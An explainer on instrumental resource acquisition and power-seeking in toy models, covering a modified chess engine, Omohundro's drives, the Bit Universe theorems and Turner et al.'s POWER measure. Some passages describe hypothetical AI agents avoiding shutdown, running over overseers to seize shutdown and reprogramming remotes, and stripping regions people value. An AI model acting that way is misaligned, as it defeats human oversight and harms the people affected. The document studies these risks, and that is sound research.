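# Instrumental Resource Acquisition by Goal-Directed Agents in Toy Economies and Games

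## What it means to seek resources as a means

Instrumental resource acquisition is an agent's gathering of money, energy, material, territory or similar assets only because they help it achieve something else. A program whose only objective is to make paperclips would collect steel and electricity for this reason. AI safety researchers study this behaviour because it suggests that a system with a narrow, harmless-looking objective could take much more than its designers intended, or weaken others who stand in its way. Much of the evidence comes from toy models, which are deliberately small, fully specified settings where researchers can work out the best behaviour or measure the learned behaviour.

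### A chess engine with an odd objective

In September 2023, Logan Zoellner offered $100 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, for an example of instrumental convergence, the supposed tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. The example had to be surprising, reproducible and not built to prove the point. A user called Hastings won with a modified copy of Stockfish, a free chess engine, made about eight years earlier to generate fake games that would make the bongcloud, a joke opening in which the king moves out early, look good.

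An engine like Stockfish searches through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, down to some depth. It scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. When Hastings modified Stockfish, this function was still written by hand. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it covered material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, among other things, and the developers removed it in version 16. Hastings added a bonus for every step the king took up the board and, as far as Hastings could remember, removed nearly everything else.

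At low search depth, the engine marched its king forward at once. At high depth, it mostly attacked the other side first, which made the march safe, and moved the king only late in the game. It also protected its queen, although the new evaluation gave no points for pieces. Hastings guessed that a queen is strong enough to be worth keeping to support further king moves. This behavior was unwelcome because the fake games needed an early king walk.

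The evidence is thin. Hastings described the details as fuzzy and supplied one sample game, the code and a playable online version. A commenter wondered whether the old weights for pieces such as bishops might have outweighed the king bonus at greater depth, but Hastings thought not. A more serious flaw, which Hastings disclosed, was that the engine still scored giving checkmate as infinitely good and being checkmated as infinitely bad, so winning at ordinary chess remained one of its goals. A deeper search finds more ways to give mate and to avoid it, and that alone could produce an attack on the opponent and a cautious king.

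A cleaner experiment would remove the mate score. The engine would then avoid mate only because a captured king can't advance, and it would have no reason to avoid mate once its king reached the last rank. Hastings agreed that this was the right next step, and noted that it would take more work because Stockfish handles mate in a different part of the code.

### States, rewards and policies

The engine is an agent, meaning it chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve an objective. Its final goal is what the objective rewards for its own sake, here king steps and, because of the flaw, mate. An instrumental goal, such as driving off the pieces that cover the king's path, is one an agent pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. An instrumental goal that serves a wide range of final goals is called a convergent instrumental goal. A resource is anything an agent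 can possess that adds to the actions it can take. The queen fits this definition well, and so does control of open squares.

Much of the formal work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In chess, a state is a position plus the few facts about past moves that the rules require, and an action is a legal move. If the opponent is treated as a fixed part of the environment, the uncertainty about the next position comes from the opponent's reply. The reward is a number attached to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

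To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. If a policy leads the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with reward R(s) in state s, its value is

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the value is the average of this sum over the possible paths, weighted by their probabilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) calculates the same value by discounting each visit a policy makes to a state according to when it occurs, multiplying it by that state's reward, and adding up the results. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

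A made-up example shows how this arithmetic can lead an agent to attack its opponent even when only its king's steps are rewarded. Suppose each step earns 1. The agent can rush ahead, taking two steps before losing the king, which is worth 1 + γ. Or it can patiently spend ten moves removing the opponent's pieces and then walk all seven steps to the far rank, which is worth γ¹⁰(1 + γ + … + γ⁶). With γ at 0.8, the rush is worth 1.8 and the patient plan about 0.42. With γ at 0.95, the rush is worth 1.95 and the patient plan about 3.6. The two plans break even near γ = 0.90, so an optimal agent with the same final goal ignores the opponent's pieces below that value and removes them first above it.

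Search depth has a similar effect in Hastings's engine. A search that stops after six half-moves doesn't count anything that happens on the seventh, so preparation that helps only later appears to waste time. Setting aside the mate score, that would account for the difference between the shallow and deep versions.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The general claim goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders took great care. It would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called such behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He also listed self-improvement, protecting the system's own goals and using resources efficiently.

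Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers. In the talk, the basic resources are space, time, free energy and matter, and having more of them helps with almost any goal.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described a chess robot that forms subgoals of getting computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and tutors. It does better to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and shut others out. If someone else already holds them, the robot can trade for them or steal them. A utility function (the score an agent gives to outcomes) that counts only chess wins does not itself rank theft below trade. The harm comes from what the objective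 leaves out, and Omohundro proposed adding cooperative terms to it and building legal institutions around the machines.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the list of drives into a thesis. He held that several instrumental values, including resource acquisition, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He paired this with a separate thesis that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. One of his examples was a machine that cares only about the total number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect.

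The paperclip maximiser has become the standard illustration of seeking resources as a means. It seeks metal and energy because it can use them to make paperclips, build machinery for making paperclips, or defend that machinery. It doesn't value these resources for themselves and isn't hostile to anyone, but no number of paperclips is enough. Bostrom thought that even a modest target might not help. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32 good ones, as long as further checks didn't take away anything it cared about.

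Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though filing taxes serves many human goals. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, makes the same point by noting that everyone on a plane has a ticket, which doesn't mean that passengers enjoy buying tickets. A paperclip maximiser needs no term for resources in its objective. Such a term would get in the way, since the machine might then hoard steel that it should be making into paperclips. Because it values resources only as a means to paperclips, it would not tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap while the factory still had paperclips to make.

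### Useful, optimal, actual

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what agents will do. Thorstad argues that this step needs its own defence. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

When studying toy models, it also helps to distinguish ideal agents from real ones. This gives three claims: that resources are useful for a goal, that an optimal agent with that goal would pursue them, and that a trained system does pursue them.

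The claim that a resource is useful is the weakest and the easiest to establish. It compares having the resource with not having it, and ignores what the agent gives up to get it. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco, which is useful for getting there but worse than buying a $400 ticket. To show that an optimal agent would pursue a resource, one has to show that no plan without it does as well. The entry also gives a sufficient condition for an optimal agent to use all the energy it can. If for every plan there is a better one that uses one more joule, then a plan that leaves a usable joule untouched cannot be the best. Whether this condition holds depends on the agent's goal and surroundings, and Bostrom named circumstances in which it fails. An agent without easy ways to get resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find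 that acquiring more is not worth the effort. Competitors of similar strength may also have taken everything already.

Mathematics alone cannot settle what a trained system will do. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its reward. Training may stop well short of the best policy, or produce a system that pursues something other than the reward its designers wrote down. Thorstad also notes that many arguments for expecting agents to pursue what is useful to them assume that artificial agents optimise goals, which may not be obvious. Hastings's engine does not show what training produces, because its behaviour came from search over a hand-written score. It does give a rough picture of two agents with the same objective, where only the one that looks further ahead makes the effort to disarm its opponent.

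Resource seeking is also a matter of degree. Several people in the bounty discussion wanted an agent that takes over its whole environment for a small task, while one objected that ordinary stockpiling already counts as instrumental convergence and that the more extreme behavior needs its own name. Thorstad similarly argues that most people pursue money but very few pursue control over humanity, so evidence that agents gather resources is not evidence that they gather them without limit. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects the claim to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

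### What a toy model can establish

A toy model can show that a stated set of assumptions is enough to produce a behaviour. In the king-march example, the assumptions are a reward for king steps alone, an opponent whose pieces can stop the king, moves that remove those pieces, and a discount factor above about 0.90. Together they produce the attack, though none of them specifies aggression. The model also lets one change a single assumption at a time to find out which ones matter. Hastings's engine falls short here because nobody can tell how much of the attack is due to the king bonus as long as the mate score stays in.

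To test whether an agent seeks resources as a means, the setting must not make acquiring them the goal. In a post, Zoellner ruled out *Civilization IV*, a strategy game in which a player might conquer the map, as too unsurprising to earn the bounty. When a commenter asked what was wrong with it, Zoellner answered that taking over the world is the game's intended outcome. An agent that grabs territory there is only doing as it was told, so a better test is a game it could win without the territory.

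The model does not show how often its assumptions hold outside the model. The paperclip maximiser takes everything because its goal has no upper limit, it values nothing else, and more material is easy to reach. Whether developers will build systems like that is a question about engineering and training, which the derivation cannot answer. Zoellner had a related worry and refused in advance any example made to order, because anyone can write a small grid world in which an agent hoards, and an outsider would have no reason to be impressed. The commenter who defended *Civilization IV* held that a theory should pass its ordinary, unsurprising tests first. That seems right for the question of sufficiency, where an example built on purpose is as good as any other. Zoellner's demand makes more sense for the question of frequency, since finding a behaviour without looking for it is at least some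 evidence that it is not rare. But Hastings's engine came to light because someone offered $100 for a case like it, and nobody had reason to report the many modified engines that did nothing of interest.

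## Why an agent uses up regions it does not care about

All the assumptions in a mathematical proof are visible, unlike the leftover mate score in Hastings's engine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) offered such a proof for resource acquisition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to answer writers who doubted Omohundro's argument, such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave humanity alone.

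Using a formal model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give conditions under which a machine that cares only about building things in the asteroid belt would draw on Earth for supplies in every best plan. Tipler's contrary view has some appeal, since such a machine has nothing against Earth and nothing to do there, but they reply that it has no reason to spare Earth either. They admit that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. Most later theorems about power-seeking, as Thorstad notes, build on a different model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, so his criticism of those theorems doesn't automatically apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

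### Regions, resources and a final score

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for it. A transition function Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ) then gives the region's next state. Nothing is random, and an action in one region never directly changes the state of another.

The regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources, R. Before acting, the agent divides some or all of the pool among the regions, never giving the same item to two regions. The resources it gives to region i, written Rᵢ, determine which actions the agent can take there. One action, HALT, needs no resources. A resource transition function TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) specifies which resources come back from the region. The next step's pool contains these returned resources and any the agent kept in reserve.

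The model can represent more than fuel and metal. It can represent a machine by including an action that turns some resources into others and is available only if the agent has the machine. It can represent space travel by making all actions in distant regions useless until the agent has collected and spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

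The utility function applies only to the final state. A strategy is a sequence of actions and allocations that ends with HALT in every region, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action at the time it takes that action. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest final utility. Unlike the Markov decision processes described earlier, the model has no intermediate rewards and no discount factor.

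### Cheap lunches and free lunches

An action is null if it returns no resources beyond those the agent put in, that is, if TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. An action there can matter to an indifferent agent only through the resources it returns, so the theorems concern whether the agent takes a non-null action in such a region.

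An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least everything it used. A cheap lunch in region i is a series of actions that all preserve resources, at least one of which is non-null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later. Their formal definition is stricter, because every step has to return what it used. The panels satisfy it only if one time step is long enough to build them and recover the energy.

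A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle or assigns to region i anyway.

### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region i and some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy that performs only null actions in region i and replaces those actions with the cheap lunch. Since the lunch never loses anything, the agent has at least as many resources at every step as under the original strategy. It can therefore carry out the rest of its plan unchanged, and every other region ends in the same state. The agent doesn't care how region i ends, so the new strategy scores the same and is also optimal. A free lunch needs no resources and is compatible with every strategy, so the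 result applies to it regardless of what else the agent values.

This result is weak because the original strategy may still be optimal, and the model has no rule for how the agent breaks ties. In the paper's informal summary, an agent will increase its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to, but Theorem 1 shows only that it may do so. The stronger claim requires the resources to be useful for something.

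Theorem 2 adds that condition. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose some plan b for those regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies the extra resources b needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

In the proof, let k be the constant utility of region i. The agent can get U(b) + k by combining b with the cheap lunch. If it takes only null actions in region i, it gets no new resources from there, so it can get at most u + k. This is less than U(b) + k, so no optimal strategy takes only null actions in region i.

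Theorem 3 drops the indifference. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the best and worst utility that region i could have in any of its states:

Δᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|

If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

U(b) > u + Δᵢ,

then every optimal strategy still has a non-null action in region i. In the worst case, the lunch takes the region from its best state to its worst and costs the agent Δᵢ, and the gain elsewhere more than makes up for it. An agent can thus care about a region and exploit it all the same.

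All three theorems concern at least one non-null action, so picking a single apple in an orchard would satisfy them. The paper also claims that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. That claim needs a further argument, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares give for a particular miniature universe.

### The Bit Universe

Each region of the Bit Universe is a row of m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit that is 0 or 1 in each region. Burning a bit takes no energy, gives the agent one unit of energy, and permanently turns the bit into X. The agent can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its utility is the total number of 1s, with each region's count multiplied by a weight wᵢ of zero or more.

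Suppose the agent gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight, and the other regions contain at least m zeros. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits of h, or all but one, because an agent that finishes with two unburnt bits in h could have done better. If a zero remains elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of the two bits and used the energy to flip that zero. If no zero remains, it must have burned some bit outside h, because the m − 2 bits it burned in h could not have supplied enough energy to flip m zeros. It could have kept that outside bit by burning one of the two in h instead and, if necessary, burned the other to turn the outside bit into a 1.

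If region h has a positive weight, an optimal agent leaves at most one 0 in it, because with two it could burn one and use the energy to flip the other to 1. The weights alone do not determine which bits the agent burns. The paper describes an agent that needs energy and can burn either a 1 in a region with a low weight or a 0 in a region with a somewhat higher weight. It burns the 0, because that bit is not contributing anything yet.

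Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in region h and have their own preferences about it. Suppose they prefer the pattern 0110. An agent that gives h no weight burns at least three of the four bits, as long as there are enough zeros elsewhere. An agent that gives h any positive weight leaves at most one zero, so the pattern disappears in both cases.

The paper concludes that the agent will disturb h no matter what it values. This is slightly too strong, since an agent that cares enough about h will not touch it if h already consists entirely of 1s. The paper argues that we should still expect trouble because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so the two are unlikely to match.

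### How much concern protects a region

A made-up example, not from the paper, shows how much weight is enough. Region h contains 1111, and each 1 there is worth w. Region a contains 0000, and each 1 there would be worth 1. The agent starts with no energy and has as many steps as it needs.

If the agent burns all of h, it has four units of energy and can flip all four bits of a, a gain of 4 in that region. If it spares h, it has to get its energy from a, so it burns two of a's bits and flips the other two, for a gain of 2. It can also burn half of h.

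| Bits burnt in h | Bits burnt in a | Bits flipped in a | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 4w |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 2w |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For every two bits the agent burns in h, it can add one more 1 in a. This exchange loses 2w in utility and gains 1, so the agent burns all of h when w is below 1/2 and none of it when w is above 1/2. At 1/2, the three plans are equally good.

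Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The best the agent can do in a without h is u = 2, and with h's energy it can reach U(b) = 4. The utility of h ranges from 0 to 4w, so Δₕ = 4w. The condition 4 > 2 + 4w holds when w is below 1/2. An agent with w = 0.4 cares about h and would leave it in perfect order if nothing else were at stake, but here it burns every bit of h.

The match is exact only because h starts in its best state and burning leaves it in its worst. If h starts as 0000, Theorem 3 still guarantees interference only for w below 1/2, but the agent burns all of h for any w below 1. It has eight zeros and can turn only four of them into 1s, so it chooses the four that are worth more. The theorem therefore understates the risk to a region that is not yet in the state the agent wants.

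### Costs and abundance

The theorems do not account for what an agent gives up to get a resource, because a "cheap lunch" by definition loses nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares then headed, announced the work in 2015. Its announcement, *New paper*, makes the broader claim that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, if those resources are useful enough to outweigh what the agents spend extracting them.

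In the example, that condition can decide the outcome. If a wall around h takes one unit of energy to break, the agent has to burn one of a's bits to get in, which leaves three to flip with energy from three of h's bits. It ends with 3 + w, compared with 2 + 4w if it leaves h alone, so it breaks in only if w is below 1/3. If the wall takes two units, the agent has to burn two of a's bits and can flip only the remaining two. It could do that without touching h, so any w above zero is enough to protect h.

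Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the resources needed to exploit Earth would deter an agent. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land offers on the order of 10⁷ joules a day from sunlight, plus 10⁸ joules stored in plants and other living matter. Humans, with modest technology, already gain more from these sources than they spend. The application of the theorems to Earth depends on this engineering claim, though the theorems themselves do not.

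They also reject Tipler's argument from abundance. Having far more energy elsewhere does not protect Earth, they argue, because an agent can take that energy and Earth's as well. This is right as long as the agent can use more. Suppose the example has another region c, also 1111, to which the agent is indifferent, and set w to zero. The four bits of c are enough to flip all of a, so u is already 4 and Theorem 2 no longer applies to h. An optimal agent may burn h but does not need to. If it had twelve zeros to flip instead of four, it would burn both regions. So abundance can protect a region, but only when there is more than the agent could use.

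### What the proofs take for granted

The utility function has to be a sum of separate scores, one for each region. This excludes an agent that values the 1s in region a only while h is intact, because burning h would reduce the value of a to nothing, and no separate score for h can express this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares chose the additive form because it lets them say precisely that an agent has no final goal concerning some part of the world. They concede that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since real physics has no built-in borders.

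Because utility depends only on the final state, the agent also doesn't care how that state came about. It has no objection to theft itself, unless the final state somehow records the theft. It is also indifferent to delay, so it would accept solar panels that take a thousand years to return the resources spent on them, provided the strategy runs long enough. An agent that discounts the future might reject them.

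The agent in the model knows exactly how every region responds and finds the best plan without effort. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" acknowledges that no real system can do this, and that its theorems may reveal little about which strategies a limited algorithm will find. According to the paper, a sufficiently powerful system that approximates maximisation would probably still strip regions it does not care about if it could work out how, but the model does not predict when a limited agent would start doing so. The paper also suggests that a model of limited agents might reveal convergent goals that a perfect optimiser does not need, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational.

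The paper also criticizes its model for placing the agent outside the regions, where nothing that happens in them can damage it. The model could represent the agent's death by adding a state after which its actions have no effect, or computing power as a resource that lets it act more often than once every hundred turns, but the paper calls such additions somewhat ad hoc. The model includes other agents only as part of how a region responds. The paper says the agent would trade with others only where seizure brought in less, but the model doesn't include bargaining, so this can't be derived from it.

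### A machine that can break

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that three of the model's assumptions matter more together than separately: the agent knows everything, it exists apart from its resources, and those resources never decay. He grants that the conclusion would probably still hold if any one of these were relaxed. But if all three are relaxed, the agent is a fragile machine that doesn't fully know what it depends on.

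A computer needs replacement chips, cooling pumps and a working power station, and it can't easily tell which parts of the world economy it depends on for them. If it overestimates what it depends on, it gives up some resources and time. If it underestimates, it may destroy something it needs to survive. Neyer expects this danger to grow with size, because a larger system has more parts to monitor and some of its sensors will be faulty. Copying itself is risky too, since two copies may disagree and each conclude that the other is broken. The safest policy may therefore be to support the complex agents around it, including people.

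This challenges a specific step in the proofs. Theorem 1 holds because extra resources can never hurt, which the model ensures by letting idle resources last forever without upkeep. If burning a region shuts down the agent's own power supply, the agent loses something, and the action is no longer part of a cheap lunch. To add this risk to the earlier example, let w be zero again and suppose there is a probability q that h contains machinery the agent can't function without, so that burning any of it stops the agent at once. Burning h is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, and sparing it is worth 2. The agent therefore leaves h alone if q is above 1/2, even though it places no value on h.

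But q measures the agent's ignorance, which the agent can reduce by investigating. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, argued that an advanced system would soon have an accurate map of the world and make its own robust hardware, so it would depend on people only briefly. He also saw a tension between protecting people, whose goals differ from the machine's, and considering an exact copy of the machine too dangerous to make. Richard Ngo made a similar point, saying that if he were such a system, he would trust copies of himself far more than the rest of the world. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, was less sure that these problems are easy to solve. A system trying to be certain that a modified copy still shares its goals faces much the same difficulty as people trying to be certain that an AI shares theirs.

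Neyer, who had worked on data centre reliability at Google, answered that even getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is very hard, and that people are cheap, repair themselves and already run the supply chain. Ngo accepted this as a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually automating people away. He added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people rather than treating them well. Neyer welcomed the distinction and shifted the question to how a machine would behave until it could replace people. This claim is narrower than his original one and more convincing. An agent that depends on a region has a reason to keep it working for as long as it depends on it, but this may not be good for those who live there.

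### Boxes, remotes and rivals

An earlier toy model includes rivals, which the theorems leave out. On a grid, a weak overseer wants exactly one box on a marked square, while a stronger robot earns a reward for every box it pushes there. If the robot plans well enough, it runs the overseer over and then pushes the boxes onto the square one by one.

Three more robots are added to the model to test whether other goals lead to the same behaviour. One has the opposite reward, one shares the overseer's goal, and one only wants to keep overseers safe. There are now two overseers, one with a remote control that switches robots off and one with a remote control that changes their goals. A robot that runs over an overseer gets that overseer's remote. The grid also contains winged shoes, which make a robot faster, and a crystal ball, which helps it predict what others will do.

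With a single robot on the grid, whether it attacks the overseers depends heavily on the situation. The robot with the opposite reward needs to get rid of them only if they could move boxes themselves or build something that could. The robot that shares their goal attacks if they might switch it off before it has finished, and the protector kills one overseer if doing so keeps the other safe. Although no robot is rewarded for its own survival, their goals converge more when all four are on the grid and the overseers sometimes press buttons at random. Three then want both overseers dead and the remotes for themselves, while the protector wants to kill one overseer and use the remote to shut down or reprogram its rivals.

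These conclusions come from reasoning about what each robot would want, without calculating how the game would end. Four robots that want the same two remotes might bargain or threaten one another, and the model doesn't determine the outcome. The Bit Universe avoids this problem by having only one agent. That agent burns h even without rivals, because there are at least as many zeros to flip elsewhere as there are bits in h.

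## Why agents favour positions with more options

Anyone who knows that the Bit Universe agent's goal is to have 1s can work out which bits it will burn. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what one can predict about an optimal agent without knowing its goal. Researchers had been arguing over whether reinforcement learning agents would seek power, and some suspected that the worry came from picturing machines as people. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The proof doesn't assume that agents have human-like instincts or are rewarded for gaining power.

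### A bicycle or the money

In a made-up shop, an agent can take either a bicycle, which it must keep for good, or money. With the money, it can buy a boat, a piano or a greenhouse on the next step, and it must keep whichever it buys. Each good earns the agent a fixed reward at every step from then on, while the shop and the money earn it nothing. Nobody knows what the agent likes, so the rewards of the four goods are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent is patient enough that waiting one step for its purchase makes no difference.

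Suppose an agent can take either a bicycle or enough money to buy one of three other goods, and its reward for each of the four goods is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent should take the money unless the bicycle has the highest reward. Each good is equally likely to have the highest reward, so taking the money is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. The bicycle's reward is 1/2 on average. The highest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent that takes the money can expect a reward of 3/4 from the best of the three goods it can buy.

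### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure of it in capitals, to keep it apart from the ordinary word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value that an optimal agent with reward function R gets from starting in state s with discount factor γ. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which whoever applies the measure has to supply. The agent follows the best policy for each R, so the average covers the results of many different plans. The rewards after the starting state have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front divides by this total, which turns the sum into an average reward per step and stops it from growing without limit as γ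 approaches 1.

An agent with the bicycle earns its reward at every later step, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. An agent with money earns the best of three rewards at every later step, so the POWER of that state is 3/4. Both figures hold for any γ between 0 and 1. In the shop, where all four goods are still available, a very patient agent has a POWER of 4/5, so even taking the money lowers its POWER slightly. Turner and colleagues therefore define power-seeking by comparison. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, taking the money is power-seeking relative to taking the bicycle.

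The preference for options depends largely on the agent having to keep the bicycle. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. If the shop also exchanged bicycles for money, the difference for an agent with γ = 0.99 would be at most 0.01. A patient agent loses almost nothing by making a choice it can undo, so the preference for options matters mainly where choices are hard to reverse.

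Another approach is to count the options. In a deterministic world, an older measure called empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of the number of steps is arbitrary, and that empowerment can rate two positions equally even when one gives the agent more control over later events.

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If it is certain that the agent values only the bicycle, with a reward of 1, the bicycle state has a POWER of 1 and the money state has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to say that money gives more POWER in most cases, without picking one distribution as the right one.

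### What happens when rewards change places

Four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four goods in 24 ways. The bicycle gets the reward of 10 in 6 of them, and a good that money can buy gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call this set of 24 reward functions an orbit. Any four different numbers give the same split of 18 to 6, so the figure of three quarters holds for every distribution that treats the goods alike and rules out ties, not just the uniform one. The averages of 1/2 and 3/4, however, do depend on the uniform distribution.

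The general proof uses a single swap, exchanging the rewards of the bicycle and the boat. If the bicycle was the clear favourite before, the boat is the clear favourite now, and the agent takes the money. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each function that favours the bicycle has its own partner that favours the money. Functions favouring the bicycle therefore cannot be the majority in any orbit. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, which the smaller branch cannot win. They apply the same argument to distributions of reward functions, and to POWER as well as optimality.

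The swap works because the money branch contains a copy of the bicycle branch. With the boat relabelled as a bicycle, the money branch offers everything the bicycle branch does, plus two more goods. The shop has three such swaps, one for each good that money can buy, which gives the ratio of three to one. In general, Turner and colleagues prove only that the larger branch does at least as well. They leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps gives stronger incentives than an environment with one.

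### The conditions

One version of the theorem holds for every discount factor, but only under two conditions. Each policy has a list of discounted visit counts, one for each state. After some relabelling of the states, the lists available after one action must include exact copies of all those available after the other. The agent must also have no way to reach the states that follow the two actions except by taking one of those actions.

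The shop fails this test because the bicycle arrives one step earlier than anything the money can buy. A less patient agent should take the money only if γ times the best of the three rewards exceeds the bicycle's reward. With uniform rewards, the probability of this is 3γ/4. At γ = 0.9, the money is optimal for 67.5% of reward functions. At γ = 2/3, each choice is optimal for half of them, and at γ = 0.5, the money is optimal for only 37.5%. If the agent also had to wait a step for the bicycle, the match would be exact and the money would again be optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

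At γ = 0.5, the money state still has more POWER than the bicycle state, so taking the money seeks more POWER even though most reward functions favour the bicycle. Turner and colleagues give a similar example in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. Because seeking POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions, it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

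Another version of the result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. This average depends only on the states the agent keeps visiting in the long run, so delays don't matter. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some reward function. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The shop meets both conditions, so the result applies there too.

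Such agents therefore tend not to settle in any particular state where they could stay forever. Three quarters of reward functions favour something other than the piano, and the same is true of the bicycle. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. Under most reward functions it would not stay there, though it may well pass through. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, however, so if its best outcome lies elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

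"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates why agents favour positions with more options using the video game Pac-Man, with the rules unchanged but the score replaced by an arbitrary reward function. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. Because staying alive keeps so many more outcomes available, most reward functions favour it, even though most don't resemble the game's real score.

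These results assume finitely many states and actions, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that many real tasks hide part of the state and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

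A person who buys a lottery ticket doesn't have the power to win in the ordinary sense, even though one of the possible policies picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a small environment. Going left leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two that require an exact action.

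One version of POWER uses the policy the agent would actually follow. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, an agent that acts at random starts with a POWER of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach three of the five outcomes has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6, so learning itself increases power here. The agent that knows three seeks power by going left, but it would change direction if it learned about the two hidden actions.

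Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli go further in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider decision-making methods ranging from optimal to random, including those that learn from the environment, and find that many are retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing the goal, or some other setting, can redirect the choice from one set of outcomes to another. Retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, even in agents that are bad at maximising reward.

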